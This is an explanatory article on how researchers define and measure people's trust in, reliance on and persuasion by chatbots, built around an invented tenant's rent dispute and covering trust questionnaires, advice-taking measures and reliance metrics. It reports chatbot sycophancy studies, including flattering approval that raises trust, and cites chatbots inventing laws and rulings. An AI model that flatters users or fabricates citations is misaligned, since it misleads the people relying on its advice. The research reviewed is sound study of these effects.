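# Measuring trust and persuasive influence in conversations with AI systems

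## What trust and persuasion mean in a conversation with a chatbot

People now ask chatbots questions they once took to a friend, an adviser or a search engine. Chatbots are programs that answer typed questions in ordinary prose, and most run on large language models. Some people believe the answer, some act on it, and some change a view they already held. Some of the researchers who study these effects began by studying pilots and autopilots, others managers and their staff or election campaigns, and they still use terms from those fields. "Trust" can mean a feeling in one study and a click on a button in the next. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers reporting experiments on trust in AI and found that only 22 defined trust, using eleven different definitions.

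An invented example helps to distinguish these concepts. Marta rents a flat for €900 a month, and her landlord has written to say that the rent will rise to €1,050 from spring. She can pay the increase or contest it before a rent tribunal. She asks a chatbot, which advises her to contest it. She would lose a fee, a day's wages and some of her landlord's goodwill by contesting a lawful increase, or €150 a month by paying an unlawful one.

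### Trust as an attitude

Researchers most often borrow their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of work on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) adopts this wording for AI partly because it is broad enough for the agent to be a robot, a car or a chatbot.

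Both conditions hold for Marta. She can't tell how the tribunal would rule, and she could lose money whatever she decides. If she asked the same question about a flat in a novel, she might feel sure that the answer was right, but she would have nothing at stake. Vereschak and colleagues would call this confidence rather than trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also makes risk a prerequisite of any trust between a person and an AI system. The distinction matters because many experiments ask people to judge a chatbot's advice on problems that aren't theirs.

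The word "attitude" matters as much. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Marta believes that the chatbot has given her sound answers before (belief). She feels that she can rely on it about the rent (attitude), means to file a complaint (intention), and files it (behaviour). Lee and See place trust at the second step. Other factors, such as workload, lack of time or a person's faith in her own judgement, also affect the later steps, so anyone who defines trust as the behaviour itself can't separate their influence from that of trust.

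An older and equally influential definition places trust a step closer to action. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. This willingness is different from actually taking a risk. In the model, a person compares her trust with the risk she sees in the situation and acts only if the trust is greater.

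*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) argues that the two definitions of trust, as an attitude and as an intention, describe consecutive steps of one process. Its example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. She has the attitude, but the risk of an unfamiliar route keeps her from forming the intention. This distinction is helpful. The paper's proposal to rename the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention seems less helpful. Vereschak and colleagues warn against using perceived trustworthiness as a proxy for trust, because a patient can think a doctor is well qualified without having anything at stake. Most of the literature on AI also follows Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude. It is better to keep "trust" for the attitude and treat the weighing of risk as the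 next step.

Mayer and colleagues also argue that people base their trust on the other party's ability, benevolence (whether it wishes them well) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles they accept). Some people are more willing than others to trust a party they know nothing about. Ability varies by task, so a question about trust needs to specify the task. Marta may trust the chatbot to write a polite letter but not to know her town's rent rules.

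Benevolence and integrity apply less clearly to software. Mayer and colleagues were writing about people, and they restrict their definition of trust to parties that seem to act of their own will. They say that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it. Later researchers on automation replaced ability, benevolence and integrity with a system's performance, process and purpose, which *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) treats as their respective machine counterparts. For Marta, purpose means who runs the chatbot and why they run it.

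### Trustworthiness and distrust

Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves trust, regardless of how its users feel about it. Visser and colleagues stress the difference between trust and trustworthiness because researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and because trust also depends on factors other than the system's merits, such as the user's expertise and personality. Some people will therefore distrust a trustworthy system, and people often trust systems that don't deserve it.

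Lee and See describe several ways trust can fail to match capability. One is overtrust, which is trusting a system beyond what it can do. Trust can also be too coarse. If the chatbot is reliable on national tenancy law but poor on local rent caps, and Marta trusts it equally on both, her trust may be right on average but too high on rent caps, the point that decides her case.

Distrust is harder to define. Lee and See use the word for trust that falls short of what a system can do. Visser and colleagues lean towards treating distrust as a separate dimension. On their view, low trust is the absence of hope or assurance, while distrust is active suspicion and vigilance, so someone can have high trust and high distrust at the same time. Marta, for example, could think highly of a chatbot's legal knowledge and still read every line with suspicion because her landlord's agent runs it. Visser and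 colleagues concede that researchers have done little to test this view.

### Following advice with and without trust

A person relies on a system when she lets its output settle a decision or a task. Compliance is broader and means acting as the system advised or asked, for any reason. If Marta had decided to contest the rise before she opened the chat, and then contests it, she complies with the advice without relying on it, because her decision was already made. She also complies without relying if the chatbot's last message invites her to join a tenants' union and she signs up because she had been meaning to for months.

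Researchers don't agree on what "reliance" and "compliance" mean. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler explain in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* that in work on alarms, compliance means acting when an alert sounds and reliance means not acting as long as none does. Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one, but use the terms the other way round a few pages later. Readers are therefore better off checking what a study's participants did than going by the term used.

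People can trust a chatbot's advice without following it, or follow it without trusting it. Marta may think the chatbot is right about the rent but still pay the €1,050, because the hearing falls on a working day and she will need a reference from this landlord next year. Lee and See mention machine operators in a similar position, who trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Anyone who recorded only that Marta ignored the advice would wrongly classify her as a sceptic.

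Now suppose Marta has little trust in the chatbot, but the deadline for filing is midnight and a lawyer would charge €400, nearly three months of the increase. She follows its advice and files because checking it would cost too much. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise observes that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. He looks trusting, but he sees no risk. Marta would be in his position if she could withdraw her complaint free of charge at any time before the hearing.

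Finally, suppose that Marta rates the chatbot nine out of ten because it has helped her with a tax form and a quarrel over a parcel. This time it advises her to contest the increase without accounting for a clause in her lease that permits it, and she contests and loses. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The definition of appropriate reliance they adopt requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

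High trust doesn't meet this demanding standard, even when the system has earned that trust. If a chatbot is right on nine tenancy questions out of ten, a tenant who always follows its advice will act correctly nine times out of ten but catch none of its mistakes. Lowering her trust in all its advice wouldn't obviously help, since she might then reject good advice along with bad. Visser and colleagues point out that the ability to find reasons not to rely on the system in a particular case protects against overtrust.

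Marta, however, could not have known that this was the tenth question, and trusting a source that is right 90% of the time may have been sensible. Wisniewski and colleagues define appropriateness by comparing the odds of gain and loss with the system's help against the odds without it, so a decision can be appropriate even if it turns out badly. The definition that Raees and Papangelis use depends on whether each piece of advice was correct. The same decision can therefore be appropriate under one definition and inappropriate under the other, so a claim that people "over-rely" on chatbots means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

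### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude, belief or action caused by communication. Unlike reliance, it usually starts from a view the person already holds. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both. Participants read about a fictional city with a flood problem, decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended, and stated how confident they were in the experts' evaluation. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered again. A shift in confidence counted as persuasion and a changed decision as reliance. One can occur without the other, as when someone loses a lot of confidence in the experts but still approves their budget.

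Persuasion doesn't require trust either. Suppose Marta's only source is a chatbot she deeply distrusts, on the website of her landlord's agent. It directs her to clause 14 of her lease. She reads the clause, finds that she agreed to a yearly rent increase, and concludes that the rise is probably lawful. The chatbot has persuaded her, but she may trust it no more than before, because she relied on the lease rather than the chatbot's word.

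That conversation gave Marta a reason she could inspect and might have rejected. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses this feature to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving her. If the chatbot had cited a tribunal ruling that doesn't exist, Marta might have reached the same conclusion by being deceived. Yazan and colleagues define persuasion more broadly, as any change in attitude that follows a communication. Their definition suits measurement better, and it includes manipulation as one way of persuading.

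Most experiments record how much a person's view changed, but not why. The researcher typically has two numbers, Marta's view before the conversation and her view after it, and these would be the same whether a real clause or an invented ruling had persuaded her. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to check what the chatbot wrote, and even a complete check would not be enough. True statements can mislead when the chatbot leaves out inconvenient ones. A false statement may have played no part in changing Marta's mind, and she may never have looked up a true one that she could have checked. Deception also ordinarily implies intent, and it isn't obvious what would count as intent in a language model. Checking the transcript can establish whether a claim was false, but not, by itself, whether Marta changed her mind for a reason she had weighed.

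### How a randomised experiment measures a change of view

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a chatbot can make tenants more willing to contest a rent rise. They recruit 1,000 tenants, describe Marta's situation to each, and ask how strongly they favour contesting, from 0 to 100. The researchers would learn little by comparing tenants who use chatbots with tenants who don't, since the users may be younger, angrier or better informed to begin with. Instead they use random assignment, in which a computer picks 500 of the tenants at random to talk to a chatbot that argues for contesting. Individual tenants still differ, but in groups of this size random assignment tends to balance everything that might matter between the two groups, including things that nobody thought to ask about.

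The other 500 are the control group, who don't hear the chatbot's case. In some studies they chat about an unrelated subject instead. People's responses drift when they answer the same question twice, and news may break during a study. The control group shows how much responses change for these other reasons. If the chatbot group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points.

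A percentage point is one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The term also applies to shares. If the proportion of tenants who file a complaint rises from 40% to 48%, it has risen by 8 percentage points, which is 20% of its earlier value. An average shift of 8 points on a scale could mean that every tenant shifted a little, or that one in ten shifted by 80 points and the rest didn't change. It doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

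The estimate also depends partly on chance, because another round of coin tosses would have produced slightly different groups. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. For two groups of *n* people each, whose answers have a standard deviation *s* (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), the interval extends about 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*) to either side of the estimate. With *s* = 25 and *n* = 500, that is 3.1 points, so the researchers would report "8 points, 95% confidence interval 5 to 11". If they repeated the study many times and computed the interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 tenants in each group, the interval would run from roughly −2 to 18, and the researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

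The interval can be trusted only if the researchers didn't search through their results for a favorable one. A team that measures twenty outcomes can expect about one of them to look like an effect by luck alone. Many teams therefore preregister their studies. Before collecting data, they file a dated plan that fixes the main question, the number of participants and the analysis. Readers can then check whether the main reported result is the one the team set out to test, though a preregistered study can still be poor in other ways.

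According to Simon, the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot, usually online. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but they may still differ from tenants in general. The fee also keeps people in conversations they might otherwise have left after two lines. Studies of trust face a further difficulty because trust, by definition, requires having something at stake, and a participant who reads about Marta's flat will not pay her rent. Vereschak and colleagues urge researchers to give participants a stake, for instance by tying part of the payment to the outcome. Without one, a participant who gives the chatbot 85 out of 100 for trust may be reporting something closer to confidence.

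## Self-rated trust and what questionnaires capture

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers usually measure people's trust in a chatbot by asking them about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. A questionnaire is a list of statements or adjectives, called items, that people rate on a numbered scale. The average of a person's ratings is their self-rated trust. Some researchers ask a single question instead, which is quicker, but if someone misreads it, there is no other answer to check theirs against.

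### The Jian scale and its scoring

Researchers most often use a 12-item questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 for people who work with automated systems. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust, such as suspicion of the system or an expectation of harm. The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "the system is dependable". Researchers who give the scale to chatbot users tend to replace "the system" with "the AI". Vereschak and colleagues estimated that more than half of publications alter a validated questionnaire in this way, and Scharowski and colleagues add that researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works.

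Jian and colleagues intended the scale to give a single score. The researcher reverses the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then averages all twelve items. Other researchers leave the distrust items as they are and report separate averages for the trust and distrust items. Suppose that Marta, the tenant with the rent increase, and her neighbour Jonas each fill in the scale. Marta has used the chatbot for months and likes it, but has found that a law it cited does not exist. Jonas has never used a chatbot.

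| | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trust items | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7, 6, 6 (average 6.0) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 (average 3.9) |
| Five distrust items | 5, 5, 6, 5, 4 (average 5.0) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 (average 2.0) |
| Distrust items reversed | 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Single trust score | (42 + 15) / 12 = 4.75 | (27 + 30) / 12 = 4.75 |

The single score makes them look identical, although Marta has strong feelings in both directions and Jonas has hardly formed a view.

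### One dimension or two

Jian and colleagues had a good reason to use a single score. In their data, ratings of trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would make them exact opposites. If that held everywhere, Marta's pattern of answers would almost never occur. But when Spain, Bustamante and Bliss tested the scale on automation in 2008, they found two related but separate factors. Visser and colleagues call adding the two together a "problematic entanglement".

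Scharowski and colleagues ran the first thorough test of the Jian scale with AI. Each of 1,485 US residents watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly. In the good version of the chatbot video, the chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. In the bad version, it said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

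The team then used factor analysis, which assumes that answers to related items rise and fall together because they share an underlying cause (a "factor"), and tests how many factors are needed to reproduce the pattern. A one-factor model fit poorly, with an RMSEA (a standard index of misfit) of 0.157 against the team's target of less than 0.06. A two-factor model lowered the RMSEA to 0.103, which was still too high, though two other indices now reached acceptable values. Two dimensions therefore fit the data better than one, but the results don't show that two is the right number.

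Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70 in this study, and even that probably overstates how closely they oppose each other, because everyone saw one good and one bad system, and the bad ones lowered trust and raised distrust. Calculating from the study's figures gives a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who watched the same kind of system.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the second factor could come from how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people who skim a questionnaire sometimes misread. Their errors can make negative items cluster together even if they measure the same thing as the positive ones. This has happened with software usability questionnaires. The distrust items also come first in the Jian scale, grouped together, so wording, position and content all change at the same point. A fairer test would shuffle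 the items and include some that express a lack of distrust in positive terms, such as "I can leave the AI unsupervised".

The team defends two factors mainly on theoretical grounds, and whether distrust is a separate attitude remains open. Reporting both averages is still better than reporting a single score, because readers can calculate the single score from the averages but not the reverse.

### Reliability and validity

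A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually check whether the items agree with one another, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with a similar spread of answers and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Scharowski and colleagues report a high alpha for both the seven trust items (0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.69 between items) and the five distrust items (0.88). But alpha also rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.5, two items give an alpha of 0.67, seven give 0.88 and twenty-seven give 0.96. A team can also raise alpha by asking the same question several times in slightly different words.

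Validity is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure, and researchers have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence. One is factor analysis. Another is whether the score correlates more strongly with related measures than with unrelated ones. Trust on the Jian scale correlated 0.85 with a questionnaire about trust in the particular situation, but only 0.41 with cheerful, alert feelings. A third is whether the score changes with a difference that should affect trust. The chatbot that answered correctly averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the one that made mistakes averaged 2.00 and 4.81.

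These differences are large, but the test was easy. Chatbots that people use for tenancy questions make mistakes that sound right, not obvious ones like claiming that the sky is brown. A scale that distinguishes these two videos may not distinguish a chatbot that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

The viewers also had nothing to lose. They rated the risk in the good chatbot's video at 8 out of 100 on average, so many of them were probably reporting confidence rather than trust, and the scores can't distinguish the two. Raees and Papangelis stress that a trust rating also doesn't show whether someone follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

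### Trust in competence and trust in good intent

Several newer scales instead divide trust into cognitive and affective trust, following Daniel McAllister's 1995 work on colleagues in organisations. Cognitive trust is the judgement that someone is competent and reliable. Affective trust is an emotional bond, together with a sense that the other person cares. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found a related division in trust in driving automation, with questions about what a system does and how it works forming one factor and questions about its purpose forming another.

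De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, applied McAllister's two kinds of trust to language models. They wrote four statements for each kind, which people rate from 1 to 5. They first tested the statements on answers that GPT-4 generated in place of human respondents, then surveyed 1,000 people in the US. They analysed the scale's structure using the 521 people who had tried a language model at least once. They dropped two statements that loaded on both factors, and a two-factor model fitted the remaining six well in a held-out part of the sample (RMSEA 0.046).

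The team calls the factors "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs", although the second measures opinions rather than actual reliance. The team chose two factors partly because the theory predicted them. With the original eight statements, two of the indices supported a single factor.

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, used pairs of opposite adjectives, with five steps between them, to measure trust. They gave 33 pairs to US crowdworkers, 151 of whom passed the quality checks. Each person read two short scenarios about a human or AI agent, such as a study tutor or a service that diagnoses illness, and rated the agent on every pair. They kept 27 pairs, 18 for cognitive trust and 9 for affective trust.

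It removed six pairs, including "malicious–benevolent", "harmful–well-intentioned" and "insincere–sincere", because they didn't load clearly enough on one factor. Perceived good intent seems to affect both kinds of trust, which would make it harder to use affective trust as a measure of that intent.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which comes from research on robots, has a separate category for good intent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it to study flattery by chatbots in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 2025 preprint lists the items, which participants rated from 0 to 7. The performance trust items are dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. The moral trust items are moral, truthful, considerate, genuine, "has integrity" and "has goodwill".

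It isn't clear how separate the factors in each of these pairs are. The correlation between the two kinds of trust was 0.77 in the first analysis by De Duro and colleagues and 0.78 in the one by Shang and colleagues. These correlations are high enough that both ratings might mostly reflect a single overall impression. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may give high ratings for warmth and then, without much thought, for competence as well.

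### How wording and timing change the answers

A drawback of scoring trust and distrust separately is that it doesn't correct for some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose that such a person answers 6 to all twelve items of the Jian scale. With the distrust items reversed, her single score is (42 + 10) / 12 = 4.3, close to the midpoint of 4, because her agreement with the distrust items largely offsets her agreement with the trust items. With separate scores, she gets a 6 for trust and a 6 for distrust, the same as a person with strong and mixed feelings.

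The problem is worse in scales where agreement nearly always counts as trust, such as De Duro and colleagues' scale. Shang and colleagues' adjective pairs are meant to avoid it, since they contain no statement to agree with. The problem matters more in comparisons between kinds of people than in randomised experiments, where people who habitually agree end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. De Duro and colleagues make such a comparison when they report higher trust among younger men than among older women.

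A single badly written item can also distort a trust score. One of the statements by De Duro and colleagues reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". Agreement could reflect the trust in the first half or the caution in the second. The team noticed that people's answers to it looked odd, and suspects that many reacted only to the opening words. It dropped two other items but kept this one, and agreeing with it raises a person's trust score, so Marta could score higher by insisting that she always decides for herself.

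People may interpret the same questionnaire item differently. If Marta rates the statement "I am confident in the AI" after a conversation about her rent, she may be rating AI in general, this product, or the advice she has just received. A single rating also cannot show that she trusts the chatbot on national law but doubts it on local rent caps.

The choice of scale also affects the trust score. The people who watched the good chatbot gave it 4.57 for trust on the Jian scale but 5.49 on the questionnaire about the particular situation, though both run from 1 to 7. The questionnaires differ in wording and scope, so it's hard to say what caused the gap. A score of 5.5 out of 7 means little to a reader who doesn't know which questionnaire produced it.

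Timing matters most when the chatbot is wrong, for example when it cites a tribunal ruling that doesn't exist. If Marta rates the answer straight away, she will probably rate it as highly as an accurate one, and her score measures how convincing the answer was. If she rates it after her lawyer has looked for the ruling, her score measures how she reacts to being misled. Researchers may reasonably want either, but they need to say which they measured.

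Ratings of the chatbot videos don't show how far trust falls after such a discovery, because viewers could spot the mistakes at once and nobody rated the same chatbot before and after learning that it had been wrong.

### Flattery, tone and the label "AI"

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much. Cheng and colleagues tested its effect on trust in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The conflicts came from online forum posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o, then a widely used model, sided with the poster when given the same post.

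In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both groups used GPT-4o, but it was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one group and as the opposite in the other.

The table gives the difference that approval made, in points on the scale from 0 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals.

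| Experiment | Participants | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

In the live chat, participants who got approval reported 8% more performance trust and 9% more moral trust. They were also more convinced they had been right and 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions.

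The effects are modest, but the rise in performance trust suggests that participants judged competence partly by whether the reply took their side. In the imagined conflicts, they rated the source of the approving reply as more capable and dependable, even though the reply contradicted what the forum's users had concluded. This is understandable, since a personal conflict has no answer to look up, but a developer who uses such ratings to check whether a model has improved could end up rewarding flattery.

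The live chat is harder to interpret because nobody outside the conflict knew who had been right, and the disapproving chatbot was instructed to condemn the participant whatever the story was. Participants who had behaved well therefore had good reason to rate it lower. The experiments also had no group that received neutral replies, so part of the difference may come from people's annoyance at criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had tested neutral replies, but readers often took them for approval.

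Tone had much less effect on trust. In the first experiment, half the replies had a friendly, human style and half a machine-like one. After the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested, style affected only moral trust. A friendly tone increased moral trust less when the reply was also flattering, though the confidence interval for this difference just reaches zero. This evidence suggests that a chatbot gains more trust by agreeing with people than by sounding friendly, at least in a single written exchange.

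The label raised trust more than approval did. In the second experiment, an AI system wrote all the replies, but the team told half the participants that a person had written theirs. This raised performance trust by 0.56 points and moral trust by 1.09. The label did not measurably change how much the replies affected participants' views of their own conduct, so participants trusted the AI less than the supposed person but were influenced about as much.

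The gap between 0.56 and 1.09 may also reflect a problem with the items. Someone who believes that software can't have goodwill or integrity has no obvious way to answer. She might enter a 0, which looks like distrust, or a number in the middle, which looks like mild approval. Part of the AI's lower score for moral trust could come from people who thought the question made no sense. A "does not apply" option would help to separate them from people who distrust the chatbot.

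### What population surveys can show

Surveys of the general public usually ask about trust in AI as a whole, and often whether people use it. With a representative sample and unchanged wording, they can show how attitudes differ between groups and change over the years. They are much less informative about the trust that forms in a conversation, because many respondents have never had a conversation with an AI system. De Duro and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans, of whom 479 had not used a language model. Those respondents' answers must reflect news reports, other people's stories or a general attitude to technology.

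The non-users trusted language models less than the users did. Using a chatbot may build trust, or wary people may avoid chatbots, and a survey that asks everyone once can't separate these explanations. The difference also makes trends harder to interpret. Suppose users rate their trust at 3.5 out of 5 on average and non-users at 2.5. If the share of users grows from 50% to 70%, the national average rises from 3.0 to 3.2, even if neither group's average changes. Comparisons between countries have further problems, since translated items may differ slightly in meaning and people in some places may be more inclined to agree or to choose extreme answers.

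People can also use chatbots without trusting them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the US, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Many kept using chatbots after serious mistakes because they felt the tools made them more capable. One medical student asked a question about investments and received an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. He carried on as before, telling the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

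A survey would record him as a heavy user with low trust, which might puzzle its readers. The interviews explain this combination, but they can't show how common it is. The team chose people who used chatbots every day, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad mistake. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which makes a chatbot.

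## Trust inferred from following and checking advice

Many researchers use questionnaires but also record what people do with a chatbot's advice, because people's use of a chatbot may not match their trust in it, as with the medical student who kept using one he had never trusted. They record whether people change an answer, paste the text into their own work, ask for a source or let the chatbot decide. Behaviour is easier to observe than an attitude, but trust is only one of its causes, as in the example of Marta's midnight deadline.

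### First answer, advice, final answer

Most of these experiments use the judge-advisor design, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley studied in the 1990s with people in both roles. In the AI version, the participant is the judge and the system is the advisor. The participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer.

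Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI took its advice or already held the same view. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them collected a first answer. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of those four also used the two-step version.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave, since they may defend that answer or think harder than they otherwise would. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice, among the few interventions that improved reliance, and requiring a first answer could well have the same effect. People rarely write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot, so these experiments may understate how readily they accept its advice in ordinary use.

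### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice. Suppose Marta puts her chance of winning at the tribunal at 40%. The chatbot puts it at 60%, and she revises her estimate to 55%. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that she moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75.

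A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, so the formula there gives 1.33 for Marta.

If her first estimate is already 60%, the same as the chatbot's, the formula divides by zero and the weight of advice is undefined. Researchers therefore have to leave out people who agreed with the chatbot from the start, even though the advice may have affected them, for instance by making them more confident.

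The measure also gives odd values when people move past the advice or away from it. If Marta ends at 70%, her weight of advice is 1.5, and if she drops to 35%, it is −0.25. Researchers can cap such values at 1 and 0, which keeps extreme values out of the average but hides anyone who reacted against the advice. A small gap between the starting estimate and the advice causes a related problem. If Marta starts at 58% and ends at 61%, her 3-point move gives a weight of 1.5, but the same move starting from 20% gives less than 0.08.

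A mean weight of advice of 0.5 can come from a group in which half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it. The measure also does not depend on whether the advice was good. If Marta's true chance was 30%, for example, the chatbot moved her estimate further from it.

### Counting good and bad decisions

Many questions don't have answers on a scale, so a person can't shift an answer by degrees. Suppose Marta's neighbour Jonas answers 100 yes-or-no questions about tenancy law, sees a chatbot's answer to each, and answers again.

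| Jonas's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Cases | What Jonas did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched in 30, kept his answer in 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Switched in 12, kept his answer in 8 |
| Right | Right | 30 | Kept his answer in all |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept his answer in all |

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. For Jonas it is 82 out of 100, or 0.82. But 40 of those matches don't show reliance, because he had given the same answer before he saw the chatbot's. The switch fraction counts only the cases in which the two disagreed at first. Jonas switched to the chatbot's answer in 42 of those 60 cases, or 0.70.

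Neither number measures whether Jonas was right to follow the chatbot's advice. His 42 switches could have been all 40 possible corrections and 2 mistakes, or 22 corrections and 20 mistakes. Researchers therefore separate the cases by whether the advice was correct. Jonas ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer 22 times (over-reliance) and rejected its right answer 10 times (under-reliance).

Two newer measures, which Raees and Papangelis credit to a 2023 paper by Max Schemmer and colleagues, look only at the disagreements. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's own mistakes that he corrects when the AI is right:

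RAIR = 30 / 40 = 0.75.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of his correct answers that he keeps when the AI is wrong:

RSR = 8 / 20 = 0.40.

The two measures need to be read together, because either is easy to maximise alone. A person who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never switches has the reverse. Someone who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would have, on average, a RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.30. The measures add up to 1 for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, however often they follow it. Jonas switched in 75% of cases when the chatbot was right and in 60% when it was wrong, so his add up to 1.15, which means he was only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

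Jonas's final answers were right in 68 cases, up from 50 before the advice. The chatbot alone was right in 70, so he would have done slightly better by following it blindly, even though blind following is by definition not appropriate reliance.

RAIR also depends on the assumption that Jonas would have repeated his first answer if he hadn't seen advice. But people sometimes correct themselves when they look at a question again. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how many of the 30 corrections would have happened anyway.

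### Three views of the same decision

Raees and Papangelis sort the experiments they reviewed into three views of reliance. Ten use the traditional view, in which reliance is judged only by whether the final answer was right. Ten use the appropriateness view, the source of RAIR and RSR, and two use the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The table applies their scheme to Jonas's answers.

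| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Jonas's cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
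| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

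The views differ most clearly on the ten cases where Jonas and the chatbot made the same mistake. On the traditional view, these cases are over-reliance, even though Jonas would have been wrong without the chatbot. The appropriateness view excludes them because the advice changed nothing.

The three views also classify Jonas's 30 successful corrections differently. Two count them as the best kind of reliance, while the dominance view labels them "beneficial over-reliance", since it seems to use "over-reliance" for any switch to the advice. Jonas therefore over-relied 22, 12 or 42 times, depending on the view.

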